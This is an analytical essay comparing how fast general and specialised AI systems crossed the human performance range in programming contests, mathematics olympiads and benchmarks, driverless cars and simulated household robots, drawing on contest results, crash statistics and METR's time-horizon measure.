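| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1 gained 134 points from the extra training on programming and another 407 from the selection procedure. A large part of o1-ioi's strength therefore came from rules people wrote for choosing among its attempts.

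An IOI problem carries 100 points, divided among subtasks that competitors can solve separately. Under these rules, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It generated test inputs, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups using a learned quality score and penalties for errors. Developers had tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for people, starting with the hardest subtasks.

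OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad under contest conditions, with ten hours for the six problems. It later gave the same problems to o3, without a procedure for working through them subtask by subtask. The company sampled 1,024 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

| System | Submissions per problem | How programs were chosen | Score |
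|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation spent | 395.64 |

The live score of 213 put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Its score with 10,000 submissions shows that it could write gold-standard programs, but it could not reliably pick them out. o3 had learned a partial substitute for the hand-built rules without being told to. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then checked that its fast program gave the same answers.

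OpenAI's researchers concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning alone was enough for state-of-the-art results, and that o3 did not need the hand-engineered procedure. This is good evidence that more training can help more than a clever strategy written by people. AlphaZero provided similar evidence in chess.

The comparison doesn't show how much of o3's improvement came from general training. OpenAI trained o3 later than o1-ioi and with much more reinforcement learning, some of it on code, and the version that attempted the olympiad also had newer training data. If o3 improved mainly because it was trained on more programming, transfer from other subjects contributed little. The researchers also didn't try the full o1-ioi procedure with o3, so the results can't show whether the procedure would still have helped.

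o3's rating of 2724 also still depended on selecting from many attempts. It made 1,162 attempts at each Codeforces problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and could submit ten. On one problem rated 2600, only 6 attempts were correct, or about 1 in 200, but o3 still received credit for solving it.

### From the 2025 finals to the 2026 olympiad

The next results came from major contests rather than simulations. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) final took place on 4 September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that 139 university teams had five hours to work on 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. According to AI News, the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11.

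OpenAI said that its system had the same problem format and time limit as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official judge marked the system's programs. The system combined several general reasoning models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. GPT-5, a released general model, therefore roughly matched the best student team, though each team has only three people sharing one computer.

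The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. In 2025 OpenAI's model came second in the division for open-ended problems, where programs compete to find the best approximate answer. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the company's models were not yet good enough for the other division, which requires exact solutions to mathematical problems.

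In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that it solved all five problems in the exact division for 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computation. He thought the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. The system solved the two hardest problems after hours of failed attempts.

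Specialised systems had also continued to improve. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest system that NVIDIA built from its own language models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on another model's worked solutions to contest problems. They also designed a strategy called GenCorrect, in which the system writes up to 200 programs in each of five rounds, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to guide the next round.

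On the six problems of IOI 2025, where gold required 438.3 points, they measured the effect of each stage:

| Model | Before contest training | After contest training | With GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (30 billion settings) | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Large (550 billion settings) | 273 | 304 | 502 |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the large one's. That fits the idea that a strong general model needs less specialised training, but the large model's contest training was also much shorter, and it had already been through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Another general model, GLM 5.2, scored about 396 in single attempts, well ahead of NVIDIA's two contest-trained models. But it dates from 2026, so its training data may have included the 2025 problems, which NVIDIA's researchers had carefully removed from their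 own contest training.

GenCorrect, by contrast, added nearly 200 points even to the large model. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also benefited from a hand-built strategy. It scored about 244 in single attempts in NVIDIA's tests, but Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had earlier brought it to gold on the 2025 problems by generating, grouping and ranking a large number of programs. So OpenAI's finding that o3 didn't need a hand-built strategy doesn't extend to language models in general.

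In August 2026 NVIDIA ran a version adapted for the IOI on that year's problems before their public release. It scored 535.4 out of 600. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) gives the top human score as 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China. NVIDIA's researchers say they kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official results.

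### How long the generalists took

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a novice-level starting point. Its Codeforces rating of 808 is about the same as the rating of the site's easiest problems. The end point depends on which people count as the best.

| First general system to reach this level | Date | Time since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top 200 active people on Codeforces (o3) | February 2025 | 9 months |
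| Above the best student team at the ICPC final | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Above all 12 finalists at AtCoder | July 2026 | 26 months |

The last row is the safest end point because it compares the system with the strongest individuals, so the best estimate of the crossing time is a little over two years. The starting point is less certain because GPT-4o was only the weakest model in OpenAI's comparison. If an earlier generalist had already reached novice level, the crossing took longer.

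Codeforces ratings are a good measure of generalist models' progress through most of the human range, but the evidence that these models have surpassed the best people comes from other contests. On Codeforces, o3 was still well behind the best people, who solved more than 85% of the problems they attempted. *Solvita* (2026) later estimated ratings of 2700 to 2850 for three language models working alone, and at least 3000 when they ran inside an agent system designed for contests. A rating of 3000 is only the bottom of the site's "Legendary Grandmaster" band.

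The closest comparison between specialised and general systems covers the middle of the human range. AlphaCode, a specialised system, reached a rating of 1238 on contests from December 2021, and AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile two years later. The general model o1-preview started from almost the same rating as AlphaCode, and o1, released about three months after o1-preview, reached the 89th percentile. By that measure, the general models were about eight times as fast.

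That ratio is probably too generous to the generalists. Google published results for only two versions of AlphaCode, so the two years between them may reflect when the company published more than how fast specialists could improve. OpenAI could also build on what others had learned in the meantime. The percentiles don't match exactly either. Li and colleagues put a rating of 1238 above 72% of recent competitors, while OpenAI put 1258 at only the 62nd percentile.

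Unlike chess, programming contests have no record of hand-engineered systems slowly passing through the human range to compare with these figures. Before AlphaCode, even large language models solved only a few per cent of contest problems. The specialised systems were all pretrained, and from AlphaCode 2 onwards they were built on general models, so they could benefit from transfer too. A difference in speed between them and the generalists therefore can't measure the effect of transfer. The comparison of pretraining data in AlphaCode is better evidence of that effect.

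Simulating contests makes the ratings less certain. OpenAI let o3 submit ten programs against the full set of hidden tests, whereas people see only preliminary results during a contest. OpenAI also limited the advantage o3 gained from working on every problem at once by giving it the median score of the people who solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. Scoring o3 on its real speed would have raised its rating.

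People's ratings may have become less reliable as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that Codeforces restricted the use of AI in contests in September 2024 but can't check whether competitors comply. The contests in OpenAI's test all took place before then. In later contests, some of a model's human opponents may be using AI.

Results also vary greatly from one problem to the next. Only one of o3's 1,162 attempts at a Codeforces problem rated 2000 was correct, but 690 were correct on a harder problem rated 2900. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) found a similar pattern on three IOI tasks. The average contestant scored between 36.8 and 38.5 on each, but the AI system's average ranged from 24.9 to 67.0. The system was at a disadvantage because it had only one submission at a time and no feedback. Its scores were also lower on the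 more recent tasks, as one would expect if it had seen discussions of the older ones in training.

Winning one contest is weak evidence that an AI system is better than human programmers in general. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, beat 804 people in an AtCoder contest for open-ended problems. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent's overall rating still corresponded to 66th place among active users. The agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

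Sakana's victory in a four-hour contest cost about $1,300 in fees for the two models. Google DeepMind described AlphaCode 2 as too expensive to run at scale, and NVIDIA's system can write 1,000 programs for one olympiad problem. Human contestants have the same number of hours but make far fewer attempts. If each model had to write one program and submit it, as most people do for most problems, the generalists would have entered the range of human performance later and might not yet have passed through it.

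## Mathematics contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students that began in 1959. Google DeepMind attempted the IMO's problems in 2024 with two specialised systems and in 2025 with a version of its general model, Gemini.

Each country can send six students. They have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics (counting and arranging things), geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Students must prove their answers, and an incomplete proof earns only some of the points.

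About half the contestants win medals and roughly 8% win gold, so the score needed for gold depends on how hard that year's problems were. It was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In 2026 it was 29 again, and 55 of the 666 students reached it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

The olympiad covers only the top of the human range. Even its weakest contestants are on their national teams, and most adults would score close to zero. Measuring how long AI takes to rise from an ordinary level also requires easier tests.

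### The specialised systems of 2024

The first of the two systems, AlphaGeometry 2, worked only on geometry. People had written rules of geometry into its symbolic engine, which works out what follows from a given figure. If the engine can't reach the required conclusion, a language model adds a point or line to the figure and the engine tries again. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a problem from that year's contest for which the model added a point that formed a right angle, creating several pairs of similar triangles that the engine needed for its proof. The language model had trained from scratch on artificial data, so AlphaGeometry 2 was partly hand-engineered and partly a single-task learner.

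AlphaProof, the second system, worked on the other subjects. It applied AlphaZero's method to proofs.

1. A version of Gemini, fine-tuned for this purpose, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
2. A pretrained language model searched for a proof or disproof of each statement.
3. Lean checked the attempts. The model then trained on the proofs that passed, which helped it to solve harder problems.
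4. During the contest, AlphaProof also invented variations of the olympiad problems and continued training on those until it could solve the originals.

Because it began with a pretrained model, AlphaProof was a pretrained specialist and, unlike AlphaZero, could benefit from transfer.

Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28, one point below gold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five students managed, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The markers were Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected the problems.

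Calling this a silver-medal performance was generous. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, so it is unclear how many they would have solved in the time students get.

Google DeepMind also tested a general Gemini-based system on the 2024 problems, in ordinary language. The company called the results promising but gave no score, so this system presumably did worse than the specialised ones.

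### The general models of 2025

A year later the general approach had caught up. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. In Deep Think mode, Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering.

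OpenAI announced the same score two days earlier for an unreleased reasoning model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had followed the students' rules and had no tools or internet access. OpenAI had not entered the olympiad's official arrangement for AI companies. Three former medallists marked the proofs instead and agreed on the score, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

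Both systems scored exactly the minimum for gold, and both failed on problem 6. The rise from 28 to 35 points amounts to only one more problem solved, on a different exam. A grader at the 2025 contest warned in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the exam varies so much that comparing years exactly is essentially impossible. Progress was clearer in the working conditions, since Deep Think needed neither a translator nor extra days.

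Specialised systems had improved beyond silver-medal standard too. In July 2025 the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, had also solved five of the six problems. General models may have caught up with specialised ones in 2025, but on this evidence they had not overtaken them.

People who marked students' work disputed how official Google's certification was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes, consult one another and hear from team leaders. The IMO's president, however, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points.

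The scores are probably right, since both companies published their proofs and readers who checked some of them found them complete. How the systems produced the proofs is less certain. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the president also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, the amount of computation or whether people had helped. The magazine says that generating many solutions and submitting the best is like having several students work separately and handing in only the strongest script.

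### How general were they?

Deep Think was less specialised than AlphaProof, but Google had still prepared it for this contest. Luong and Lockhart disclose three kinds of help:

- further reinforcement learning that could use more data on problem-solving and theorem-proving
- access to a selected collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems
- general hints in its instructions on how to approach olympiad problems

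They also thank 50 people by name for providing data and evaluations. Students preparing for the olympiad get much the same help, so none of it is cheating. But it means that some of Deep Think's skill came from practice on olympiad-style mathematics instead of transfer from other subjects, which makes it partly a pretrained specialist.

OpenAI disclosed much less. Wei said that its model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". That resembles the company's earlier finding that o3 could beat o1-ioi at programming without a hand-built strategy. Wei's statement describes the method but not how much olympiad mathematics was in the training data.

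Tests of models already available to the public are more informative. MathArena, which tests models on new contests, gave several of them the 2025 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points, six short of a bronze medal, even though MathArena's procedure chose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Other researchers then got the same model to solve the first five problems with a more elaborate procedure and a few hints, such as to use induction on the first problem. An ordinary general model could therefore write most of the necessary proofs in July 2025, but it needed a good deal of outside help to do so reliably.

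### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each announced a score of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded the solutions. Xiaohongshu also said the rules barred people from choosing among a system's answers, though they apparently did not bar the system from doing so.

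Deedy Das, an investor, said he gave the problems to four other models and each scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Claude marked those answers, so those scores are much weaker evidence.

| System | Year | Score | Gold threshold | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 | 29 | Gowers and Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
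| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists |
| Huawei's Celia | 2026 | 42 | 29 | The organisers |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 2026 | 42 | 29 | The organisers |
| Four models tested by Das | 2026 | 42 | 29 | AI agents |

Seven students also got full marks in 2026, so AI had matched the best contestants, and no higher score is possible. A perfect score doesn't mean AI is as good as the best mathematicians, because the contestants are all under 20 and research problems can take months.

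It is hard to tell how general the two Chinese systems are. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Dots-note-3.0 was still in testing and was the lightest of three models in its family, so the result probably did not require an unusually large model. But neither company has published enough about its computation or number of attempts for a proper comparison.

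Google's models scored much higher when they used more computation while answering. Google DeepMind (2026) plotted Deep Think's scores on olympiad-level problems against this computation. Scores rose steadily as computation was multiplied, and the January 2026 version beat the July 2025 one throughout, reaching about 90%.

### From school problems to the olympiad

Language models started from a much lower level. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a sample. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems scored 55%, with a second model choosing among its answers. Google's general model PaLM passed the children in spring 2022, scoring 74% when it answered each question many times and gave its most frequent answer.

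MATH, also from 2021, has 12,500 harder problems from school contests. A computer checks only the final answer, so a model can score well without being able to write a proof. Dan Hendrycks and the test's other creators gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%. A three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90%, missing two problems through arithmetic slips. The language models of the time scored below 7%.

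These two people's scores on MATH mark a low and a high level of human performance. Both general models and models specialised for mathematics have improved from the lower level to the higher one.

| Kind of system | First to reach 40% | First to reach 90% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for mathematics | Minerva, June 2022 (50%) | Mathematical version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 (91%) | 23 |
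| General | GPT-4, March 2023 (about 42%) | o1, September 2024 (95%) | 18 |

The general models took five months less to get from the weaker student's level to the stronger's, but they reached both levels later. That difference is too small to mean much, because scores on 20 questions could easily be off by 10 points for the weaker student and 7 for the stronger. The two specialised systems also chose from many answers to each problem, while the general models were scored on single attempts.

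The comparison also does not isolate the effect of transfer, because both kinds of system had broad pretraining and some specialised training. Google made Minerva by training PaLM, a general language model, further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. OpenAI disclosed that it had added problems from the training sections of MATH and GSM8K to GPT-4's training data.

General models went from the level of the student who disliked mathematics to the olympiad's gold-medal threshold in 28 months, from March 2023 to July 2025. If dots-note-3.0 counts as a general model, they matched the best contestants a year later, after 40 months in all, or a little over four years counting from the children's score on GSM8K.

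These longer figures are less reliable than the 18 months on MATH alone because they combine tests of different skills. GPT-4 had to produce answers, while Deep Think had to write proofs. The longer figures are still useful because, unlike the GPQA figure, they start near the level of an ordinary person.

Mathematics also has no hand-engineered system that passed slowly through the range of human performance, with which to compare these times. Programs have proved theorems since the 1950s, but none of the older ones has results on contest problems that can be compared with people's scores.

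### FrontierMath

The steepest recent rise in mathematics scores came on FrontierMath Tier 4, which can't be used to measure how long AI took to cross the human range. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are meant to resemble research. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

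The two scores come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, but Epoch published a corrected version with 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Those errors may have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the original problems, so its models' scores warrant some caution.

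The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured how people, from beginners to experts, perform on Tier 4. Beginners would score zero, as would most mathematicians outside their own fields, so the 5% score in 2025 may already have been better than almost any individual could achieve alone. The closest human baseline is a contest that Epoch held in 2025 for about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists. They worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access and solved an average of 19% of 23 FrontierMath problems. Those problems were mostly easier than Tier 4, and a team's score after a few hours is a poor guide to what an expert could do in a month.

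Models' results also depend on which research problems they get. Asharq Al-Awsat mentions a study, reported in July 2026, in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. Astra came out later and may do much better, but a model that masters one set of research problems will not necessarily be as good at research in general.

### The olympiad bet

Few people expected this so soon. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

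Yudkowsky won the bet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes after the 2025 results, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. The terms had caused some confusion because early messages mentioned the end of 2025 as the deadline. Christiano explained in a comment copied in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before that year's contest.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet their credibility on whether an AI would win gold. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so anyone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much as Christiano's. Had no AI won gold, the shift towards Christiano would have been only about 10%, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano thought it would be reasonable to adjust by less than this calculation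 implies, because neither man had studied the question closely.

Christiano did better on a second prediction, which gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Under a rule he had set in advance, the hardest problem would usually be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 in a year like 2024, when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year but not problem 3. In 2025 both gold-level systems failed to solve problem 6.

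He had allowed for a machine winning gold by luck, since some geometry problems and equations are easy for specialised programs and hard for people, and a paper might happen to favour them. One commenter, a former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought that a dedicated program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving its last problem. This proved right for geometry, where by April 2024 a hybrid system could solve 27 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist. The winning systems of 2025 did not need a favourable paper, because they could attempt every subject in ordinary language.

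Christiano's 8% was mostly a judgement about how hard the problems were. He wrote beforehand that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that investment in theorem-proving had been low, so the outcome does not show that forecasting from past rates failed. Slow progress in a field that few people are working on is a poor guide to what will happen once large companies take it up.

A forecast for the MATH benchmark was further off. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but Minerva reached 50% in June 2022.

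## Driving and household robots

Most adults can drive a car and clear a table, but hardly any could win a medal at the mathematical olympiad. The order of difficulty has been almost the reverse for AI. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities after two decades of work, and household robots still fail at most chores, even in simulation.

### From a desert race to driverless taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, and Stanford University's Stanley won. The vehicles had the route in advance and met no ordinary traffic, so the race was far easier than a learner's drive through a city.

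Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. The company opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the service provided about 450,000 trips a week in late 2025. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025.

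### Waymo and the average driver

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas. The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles travelled. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

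| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, over a distance in which human drivers would have been in about 58. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, presumably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

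Waymo produced these figures itself, so the independent check by IIHS matters. IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage. No other company discloses its mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the others.

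Both comparisons use the average driver in those cities as the human level, and that average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers crash less often. Waymo has modelled such a driver in other research, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate to compare with.

Insurance claims allow a slightly harder test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. The second comparison is with cars that have better safety equipment, but it still includes drunk drivers.

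The evidence therefore indicates that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average local driver, at least on city streets in places with little snow and with remote staff available to help. It is not known whether they are safer than the best drivers. Crash rates also measure only part of driving skill, since a car that stops and blocks the road whenever its software can't handle a situation will rarely hurt anyone.

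The first of these comparisons, a 2024 study described in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), had a similar result, with 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo had therefore passed the average driver by 2024 at the latest, up to 19 years after the race in the desert. The time cars took to cross the human range is unknown, because nobody tested the early vehicles against learner drivers to establish when they entered it.

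Some of those years also went into proving that the cars were safe. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, and the 2024 study had half that distance. By contrast, a language model can sit a 200-question exam in an hour. Even a perfect driverless car built in 2015 would have needed years of cautious testing before anyone could have known how good it was.

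In 2020, Ngo predicted that specialised systems would master driving well before general ones. This prediction has held so far, as no general-purpose model has a record on public roads comparable to that of specialised systems.

### From modules to single networks

In early self-driving cars, one module detected objects, another predicted where they would move, and a third planned a path, often by rules that engineers had written. Robots used a similar arrangement. A newer design, the vision-language-action model, replaces these modules with one network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a network usually starts from a model pretrained on pictures and text from the web, so it may benefit from transfer. Stanford HAI mentions a driving model of this kind, Alpamayo 1, which also outputs explanations of its decisions.

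It is hard to tell whether the change has made cars improve faster. Waymo publishes its crash rates by city and type of crash, but not by software generation. Its paid trips in California rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025, but that growth depended on permits and the number of cars as well as on how well the cars drove. Improvement over time is better documented for Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which still requires the driver to supervise it.

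### METR's time horizon

The Tesla record comes from a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people on it. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is an hour, however quickly the model itself works.

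To estimate the horizon, METR assumes that longer tasks are harder in a regular way:

odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(*t* ÷ *h*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how steeply difficulty rises with task length. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance of success. METR's software tasks give a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks but only 35% of two-hour ones. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its horizon, which agrees with the finding in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure.

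The time horizon of the best models on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) revised its tests and found a similar doubling time of 196 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores to extend the method to other fields.

| Field | Horizon of the best models, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
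| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not on the same scale | About 20 months |

METR calculated the driving figure differently. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the car stops driving itself, from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners. It converted the distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. For example, a car that disengages once every 100 minutes on average has an even chance of driving for 69 minutes without disengaging, so its horizon is 69 minutes.

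One weakness of this method is that owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. Another is that METR had to leave out Waymo, which it considers probably far ahead of Tesla, because Waymo does not publish the necessary data. The doubling time of 20 months therefore applies only to Tesla.

A 50% horizon is also a very low standard for a car. In Waymo's comparison, the average human driver has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or 8,800 hours at city speed. That is a horizon of about 6,100 hours under METR's method for converting disengagements. A system that starts at one hour would need between 12 and 13 doublings to match it. That would take about 21 years at Tesla's rate, or about four years if the horizon doubled every four months. This estimate is crude, because most disengagements would not have ended in an injury. But it suggests that progress towards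 human-level driving has been slow both because systems improved slowly and because human drivers are extremely reliable by the standards of AI.

Tesla replaced most of its hand-written rules for city driving with a single learned network in early 2024. METR fitted its trend to the whole period and did not test whether improvement sped up after the change. It described growth in every field it examined as exponential or slightly faster, which is consistent with some acceleration but is weak evidence of it.

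### Household robots after the 12% figure

In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot with wheels and two arms had to complete 50 chores in virtual houses. The best team fully completed 12.4% of them. Stanford HAI reports this result in its highlights as robots succeeding at only 12% of real household tasks. The tasks are real in the sense that they came from surveys of what people want robots to do. The same chapter gives a success rate of 89.4% for RLBench, a set of short tasks such as stacking objects, up from about 48% in 2022.

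The 12% figure is already out of date. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who came second in the following year's challenge, report its results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, compared with a human operator | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Best team, chores fully completed | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Best team, average share of each chore's goals met | 26% | 68% |

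Even if the new chores were easier, they do not explain the rise. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another entry completed 41.4% of attempts at the original 50 chores, though on the public versions, not the ones held back for the final ranking. In 2023, the best team in a different challenge that also involved moving objects around simulated homes scored 10.8% (*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024)). Scores from separate contests don't form a proper trend, but these look more like a slow start followed by a jump than steady progress.

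A crossing time can't be calculated here either. The organisers have not published a success rate for people, and any adult could presumably do nearly all of these chores by hand.

Two common explanations for robots' poor performance, safety and the limits of their bodies, do not apply to the challenge. Nobody can get hurt in a simulation, so safety requirements did not hold the teams back. People operating the virtual robot by remote control had recorded 200 demonstrations of every chore, averaging just under six minutes each, so its body was capable of the work. On real robots, weak grippers, missing touch sensors and breakdowns may still matter a great deal.

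Reliability was a larger problem. A chore consists of many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 93% of the time will finish the chore less than half the time. When He and colleagues picked the best result for each starting situation from all their past trials, their success rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. Their robot could do most of the chores some of the time. A programming system can write a thousand programs and submit the best, but a robot can't undo some physical mistakes, such as dropping eggs.

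### Learning from other robots

A shortage of data better explains the slow start. Language models learn from billions of pages that people had already written, whereas someone has to operate a robot or run a simulation to produce robot data. The 2026 challenge supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, roughly what one person works in a year. If data is this scarce, training on data from other tasks and other machines should help a lot.

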